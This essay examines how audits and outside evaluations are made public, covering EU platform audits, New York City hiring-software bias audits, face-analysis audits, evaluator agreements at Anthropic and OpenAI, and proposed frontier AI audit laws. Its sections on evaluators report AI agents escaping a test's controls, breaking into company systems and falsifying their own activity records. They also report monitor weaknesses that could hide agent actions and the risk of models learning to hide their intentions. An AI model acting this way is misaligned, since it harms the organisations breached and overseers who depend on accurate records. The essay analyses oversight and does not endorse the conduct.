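The EU has so far kept the duty to publish. When the Commission proposed to simplify many of the EU's digital laws in November 2025, it left out the Digital Services Act (Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). On December 4, 2026, the Commission began collecting comments for an evaluation of the act, which it aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

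The audits will also soon cover ChatGPT, a leading AI product. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, because it can search the web, and the additional duties apply from January 2027 (National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). OpenAI will probably have to publish the first audit in 2028. That audit will cover the duties of a search engine, such as assessing risks to minors and elections.

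### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion. Since July 5, 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. The main measure is the impact ratio:

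impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though the audit might help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

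About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that the students found audits from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

### Why silence was not a violation

Nobody could show that the 373 employers had broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. A tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use fits this description. Two companies could rent the same software, and only the one that gave more weight to the score would need an audit.

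An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might use it in a way that falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. It might also have commissioned an audit and hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

This undermines the usual logic of compulsory disclosure. In Los Angeles, every restaurant had to display a grade card in its window, so a restaurant without one was obviously hiding something. Applicants can't draw the same conclusion from an employer's silence, so staying silent doesn't harm the employer's reputation.

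Posting an audit that shows bias can expose an employer to a discrimination suit, which can cost far more than the city's penalties for breaking the law. Those penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the researchers' suspicion that lawyers were advising some employers that breaking the law was safer than publishing evidence of bias. The published audits fit this suspicion, since 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 distinct reports that the students found were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had good reason not to post them.

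Industry lobbying helped shape the narrow definition, according to earlier research cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find, which came to 116 in 44 reports. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

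The search was slow because the city keeps no central collection and employers post audits in different places and formats. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a copy.

Gerchick and colleagues also showed that good ratios can depend on missing data. In an invented example, the software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also rejects another 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the true selection rate for women is 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.7. The researchers found that many of the audited tools could fail the four-fifths rule once they accounted for applicants with missing data.

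### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. But candidates rarely know that software has rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called it "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked companies (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed. The department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

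Better checking would help, but the auditors could describe these only as possible violations. Whether the rule applies depends on what happens inside each company, and more inspectors cannot fully fix that. A central register would help more if every employer that uses hiring software had to file an entry, including those that believe they are exempt. Inspectors could then check the reasons for an exemption, and a false entry would itself be a violation.

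The department has promised improvements, and the law remains in force. In 2026 the city council ordered a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026)).

### When researchers named face analysis companies

Outsiders had already shown they could put pressure on AI companies without any law. In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They tested three companies' products on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and named the companies. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

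Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study? | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
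| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. This is good evidence of specific deterrence, and the results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that general deterrence was weak. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, and a better score on those photographs does not guarantee equal improvement elsewhere.

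The researchers could do this because anyone could buy access to the software and send it pictures. They did not have to wait for a company to decide that a law applied to it. Hiring software is harder to test from outside because the results depend on applicants' records that only the employer or its supplier holds.

Amazon disputed the study, arguing that guessing gender is different from recognizing a face and that the researchers had not used its latest version. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or Black than when they were white, so the problem was wider than the one the three companies had reduced.

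In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law regulated it. The protests were probably the immediate cause, but for two years critics had been able to cite the published error rates as specific evidence against these products. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender-guessing feature, the one it had improved the most.

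## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI and what they may publish

Researchers could test face analysis software without permission, but they can't examine a frontier AI developer in the same way. The company may use its strongest models internally before releasing them to the public, and only it knows how it trained them and how closely it monitors them. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have given some outside evaluators access under voluntary agreements. The companies and evaluators have negotiated how much the evaluators may tell the public.

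Most of these agreements involve Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Donors fund METR, which takes no payment from the companies it examines but does use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Anthropic released an outside review by METR with it. METR's staff had read the full text as well as the public version, so they could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed passages for good reasons. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four tests:

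- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Were its stated reasons accurate?
- Did it strike a fair balance between its own interests and the public's?
- Did the missing text matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions justified on balance and asked Anthropic to summarize one that covered how much more capable the new model was than an older one. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but did not publish the estimate. Readers of the European platform audits have no similar help in judging redactions.

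The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised its report. But METR managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers.

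Anthropic read METR's review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. METR understood informally that Anthropic was only checking for leaks. Anthropic's power was more explicit in March 2026, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, disclosed that the company could veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto and required only a change to the wording of one minor criticism. METR said it wanted to limit the company to redactions in future.

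The March review includes details that a grade would leave out. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had originally thought this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the one covering the version it first received. Readers could therefore see which problems Anthropic had fixed, which they can't do with inspection reports on audit firms.

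METR's next review, in May, was less favorable. METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that Claude automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence. So the voluntary terms allowed METR to publish criticism, though METR was criticizing the quality of an argument, not reporting a dangerous model.

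This report had no marked redactions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out other non-public evidence. Checking redactions only works for facts that the company wrote down.

The same month, METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal models with METR and then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Any company could also withdraw partway through, so one that expected an embarrassing result could leave before publication.

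### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to study what the agents had done and why. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's account.

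The evaluators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than a hundred. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

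The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators agreed not to assess its safeguards, the extent of the breach, the quality of its own investigation or its plans for repairs. Their report describes the agents' behavior in great detail but does not judge whether OpenAI met any requirement, so it contains no inspection finding in the strict sense.

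OpenAI also controlled the data. It planned a two-day visit, during which it provided about 285 records of what individual agents had done, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and on the third visit they worked with about 1,300 records that covered more than 90%. They learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but it was not obliged to offer them.

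The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. They had taken no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR had no fee to lose, but it still had reason to consider whether companies would give it access again.

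### Promises in September and bargaining in October

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded assessments, which give outside evaluators nearly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as employees have. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access that day, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

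Late that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the accord did not specify how the evaluations should work. Evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control over findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

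Reuters reported in mid-October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as October 5 both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

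Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

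Both replies are broadly consistent with the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking control over the whole text but did not deny seeking control over parts of it. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position had softened by October 8.

Soon afterwards, evaluators published the results of a pilot at OpenAI that did not follow the standard practice OpenAI had described. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary on October 22, but they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring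 system in pilot review*. The pilot predated Altman's promise, and the evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15 Anthropic announced three levels of access for outside evaluators, which Reuters described as follows:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
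| Middle | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier, with no veto | METR |

Anthropic was also working out terms with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and holding early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. It told its staff they could share information with the team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The team may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction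 was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

That right to object is an improvement on the March veto. If METR announced that Anthropic had removed something important for no good reason, journalists and legislators could demand an explanation without knowing what had been removed. But an objection wouldn't restore the missing evidence, and METR would have to decide whether each dispute was worth damaging its relationship with the company.

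The team must also keep its work secret from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets but means fewer people can check the team's judgment.

The lowest tier is effectively a probation period. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A new evaluator therefore has a reason to be agreeable while the company can still block its report.

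Unlike the resident examiners at large banks, METR is there by Anthropic's choice and not by law.

### The November report on faster AI research

On November 5 METR published its most important findings about Anthropic so far. Between August 12 and October 29, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of the acceleration probably came from AI. This matters for safety because a company that uses its models to help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than its precautions allow for.

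Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR told readers this and said the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote, "We redacted a lot", in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too.

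The second reason is serious, and few industries in the earlier cases could have given it. Publishing how a factory broke a pollution limit, for example, doesn't help other factories pollute. But the deletions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider who can't read the deleted text can't tell which purpose the deletions mainly serve.

METR criticized Anthropic despite the redactions. KSL reported that METR had read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a comparison that required access to both.

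Anthropic's frontier AI framework, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised new safety measures and a report assessing Anthropic against its own rules.

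McCandlish also said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators, because it had begun long before. It therefore doesn't test the narrower redaction rules that Anthropic announced in October.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details differ from one assessor to the next, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz:

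- **Apollo Research**, a safety lab, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.
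- **Transluce**, another research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two also intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and correct training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

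Apollo's terms are the most specific. OpenAI can redact evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its case. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule should prevent errors based on one person's memory, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the most revealing kind of evidence.

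UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees can talk to the METR team much as they would to colleagues. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

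These critics are right that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Unlike employees, these assessors can't open the company's chat system and ask any staff member a question. The projects could still uncover serious problems, and OpenAI presented them as a first phase.

### Three dismissals

The announcement came soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether this was justified.

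The three researchers focus on what OpenAI would not share. They see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal. Balesni had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

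These accounts don't show whether the dismissals were fair, which depends on what the researchers passed on and to whom. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. An evaluator needs employees to bring up questions it didn't know to ask, and a contract about redactions can't protect employees who do.

### What changed by December 2026

By December the public could read METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports, the Hugging Face investigation, the study of research speed and the summary of the pilot at OpenAI. The highest tier at Anthropic and the November agreements at OpenAI were too new to judge by their results. METR's list of publications, which has entries up to November 5, includes none labeled as the embedded team's work.

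Both companies made changes because of these reviews. Anthropic corrected its claims about training and rewrote weak arguments. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting the monitoring system it uses, but METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes. None of these changes involved delaying or withdrawing a model.

Most of the corrections also came before publication, while the evaluators and the company were exchanging drafts. A confidential review might have led to some of them, but Anthropic knew METR would publish its opinion, which gave the company a reason to fix a weak argument instead of defending it.

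Publication also brought the findings to people who could use them. METR's president testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident in September. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Investors may be less useful here than they were for mine safety. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported that the company's research had sped up, and many investors would see that as good news.

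### When the company chooses the evaluator

In the deterrence model, voluntary evaluation carries no fine (F is zero), so all the pressure comes from reputational loss. The chance that people notice a finding (q) is high because news organizations around the world cover these reports. The weak point is the chance that an evaluator finds and reports a problem (p), because the company influences it through the choice of evaluator, the scope, the data and the redactions.

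METR is better placed than most auditors to resist pressure from developers. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't depend on any one company for money, though it still needs the companies to give it access, as the Hugging Face investigators admitted. A developer that disliked METR's findings could turn to a more cautious evaluator, as X did after FTI criticized it.

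Openly breaking the no-veto promise would hurt Anthropic, because the company made the promise publicly, METR would presumably object, and the breach would become news. Openly violating Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions would do similar harm. These terms are most useful for a report already under way.

They offer much less protection against a company that loses interest. It can agree to a narrower question next time, provide data more slowly, or decide not to renew. OpenAI wouldn't have to cancel anything, since Apollo's project ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks.

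## What audit laws and government testing of frontier AI make public

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the report. A bill in Congress would require the same nationally. California, New York and the European Union rely mainly on what developers report about themselves, while the American and British governments test models that companies voluntarily provide.

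### The Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework for catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

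From the same date, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company substantially complied with its duties
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the procedures for managing them
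- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The company must publish a copy of the report and a high-level summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. An AI developer in Illinois will not be able to keep criticism secret by fixing the problem within a year, as audit firms can with criticism of their quality controls. However, the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the auditor will need some months of conduct to examine, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

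Each company writes the framework that the auditor checks it against. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the risks from models used only inside the company, but does not set a minimum level of safety. EY had a similar problem when it audited Facebook against Meta's own reading of European law. A company with a strict framework has more ways to fail the audit, and it can loosen a rule if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

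An audit against a company's own promises can still be valuable. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If a company did so, an auditor in Illinois would have to determine whether it then did what its framework required. The auditor must also check whether the company has made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

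The rules on independence are basic. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if it is disappointed. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that uses a developer's models for free, as METR does, would qualify.

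Few organizations may qualify as auditors at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing for the law firm's clients, notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no established standards exist for this kind of audit. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures. He has a point, but if every state waited for a finished standard, auditors would have little experience to base one on.

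Auditors will get all the materials they reasonably need, including the full text of anything the company published with redactions. The Act does not mention staff interviews or access to computer systems. The company may forbid note-taking and copying and impose confidentiality, so an auditor who thought a redaction was unjustified might be unable to tell the public. METR can tell the public if it thinks a redaction by Anthropic is unjustified.

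### What Illinois officials can read

The developer prepares the public version of the audit report and may remove material where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Readers of the European platform audits do not get these reasons.

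Anyone outside the developer will find it hard to check the reasons. The developer must send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act also requires it to give them access to the report "with redactions, upon request", which, read literally, means the version they already have.

The wording may be a mistake. A later provision exempts any unredacted audit report held by the agency or the attorney general from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected them to have one. The same list of exemptions appears to contain another error, since it refers to employee reports made under section 30, but the rules on those reports are in section 20. However, the sentence on access mentions redactions twice, so it is hard to argue that it means the full text. Officials might also get a full copy in other ways, such as during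 a lawsuit, so the exemption would have some use even if that sentence is read literally.

If the literal reading is right, Illinois officials will have less information than the European Commission, which receives platform audits in full. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and excessive redaction would presumably count as a failure. But the attorney general would have to suspect a violation without seeing the redacted text. The best lead would probably come from an employee. The Act protects staff who work on serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the state.

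The exemption from public records law also covers auditors' working papers, companies' reports of safety incidents, and their quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. From 2029, the agency must report to the legislature on incidents every year, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. The Act therefore guarantees the public an outsider's findings about a named developer only in the redacted audit report.

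### A fine of 0.2% of revenue

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a compliant report or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine for online platforms, 6% of turnover, would be 30 times as high for the smaller company and 3,000 times as high for the larger one.

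Suppose a passage in an audit report would lose the developer $20 million in business if customers read it. The fine for unlawfully removing it would be at most $1 million for a first violation, even if the attorney general was certain to find out. In the deterrence model, the fine F is too small to matter, so the pressure has to come from reputational loss, including the embarrassment of being caught hiding a finding.

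Illinois's law has one advantage over New York City's law on hiring software, under which employers can publish nothing without obviously breaking the law. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must register with the Illinois agency, which will publish a list of those registered, so journalists will know which companies owe a report. There are also few enough companies of this size that an unregistered one would be easy to spot.

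### Audits and licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. The bill would create two kinds of review.

The first is a yearly compliance audit, worded much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would cover heavily funded laboratories with modest sales, which the Illinois threshold misses. A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies could not set the standard entirely by themselves. Auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as documents.

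The drafters copied the odd Illinois sentence about access to the redacted report. They closed the gap it leaves by separately requiring the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

For the second, more ambitious review, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An honest company could follow its framework perfectly and still fail this test. The test is also very hard to apply, because two competent verifiers could easily disagree about how to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death.

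The process would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It must disclose any limits on its access.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will carry out the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion. By the same deadline it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the original report.

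Sending the report to the official and the company at the same time makes it harder for the company to bargain over the final text, although the two could still exchange drafts beforehand.

The developer would choose the verifier, but a lenient verifier would risk losing its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Auditors of European platforms face no such rule. The threat of revocation is probably strongest for failures that become obvious, since officials may never learn of a danger that both the verifier and the company overlooked. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

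Fines would be up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A developer that withheld a report for a year could owe $365 million, while the maximum in Illinois for the same first offense is probably $1 million.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave unpublished

The bill would publish the verifiers' regular reports, but several of the most urgent documents would stay with officials.

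| Document | Would the public get it? |
|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit | Yes, redacted, within 30 days |
| Verifier's regular report | Yes, redacted, within 30 days |
| Verifier's supplemental report, when an earlier conclusion no longer holds | No duty to publish |
| Developer's response and the verifier's opinion of it | No duty to publish |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | No, but Congress would get anonymized totals |
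| Provisional order to suspend or restrict a model | No duty to publish, but Congress would get a copy within three days |
| Final order to suspend or restrict a model | Yes, redacted |

If a verifier approved a company's safeguards in March and discovered in May that they no longer worked, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The public might go on reading the favorable March report until the next regular one in September. A short delay in publishing the supplemental report could be sensible if it described a weakness that criminals could exploit, but the bill doesn't require publication even after the company has fixed the weakness.

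If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days. Customers would notice if a popular product disappeared, but they might not notice an order about a model the company used only internally.

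A release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office quotes a supporter of the bill on an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, apparently the system involved in the Hugging Face incident. The supporter said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, the developer would report it confidentially. The verifier might discuss it in its next report, subject to redactions, but nothing guarantees that.

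Under the redaction rules, a developer could also remove information to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that Illinois lacks. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring. But the verifier's main task is to assess these mechanisms, so a developer could use this ground to remove much of the evidence on whether they work.

The bill would let the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general request a review of a redaction in a verifier's report that looked too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the unredacted text. The verifier, journalists and members of the public could not request a review. The bill sets no deadline for the developer to restore the text if it lost.

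### The dispute over state laws

The most controversial part of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind this provision targets, even though the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. If Congress had passed the bill as introduced, it could have eliminated the country's first compulsory frontier AI audits before any took place.

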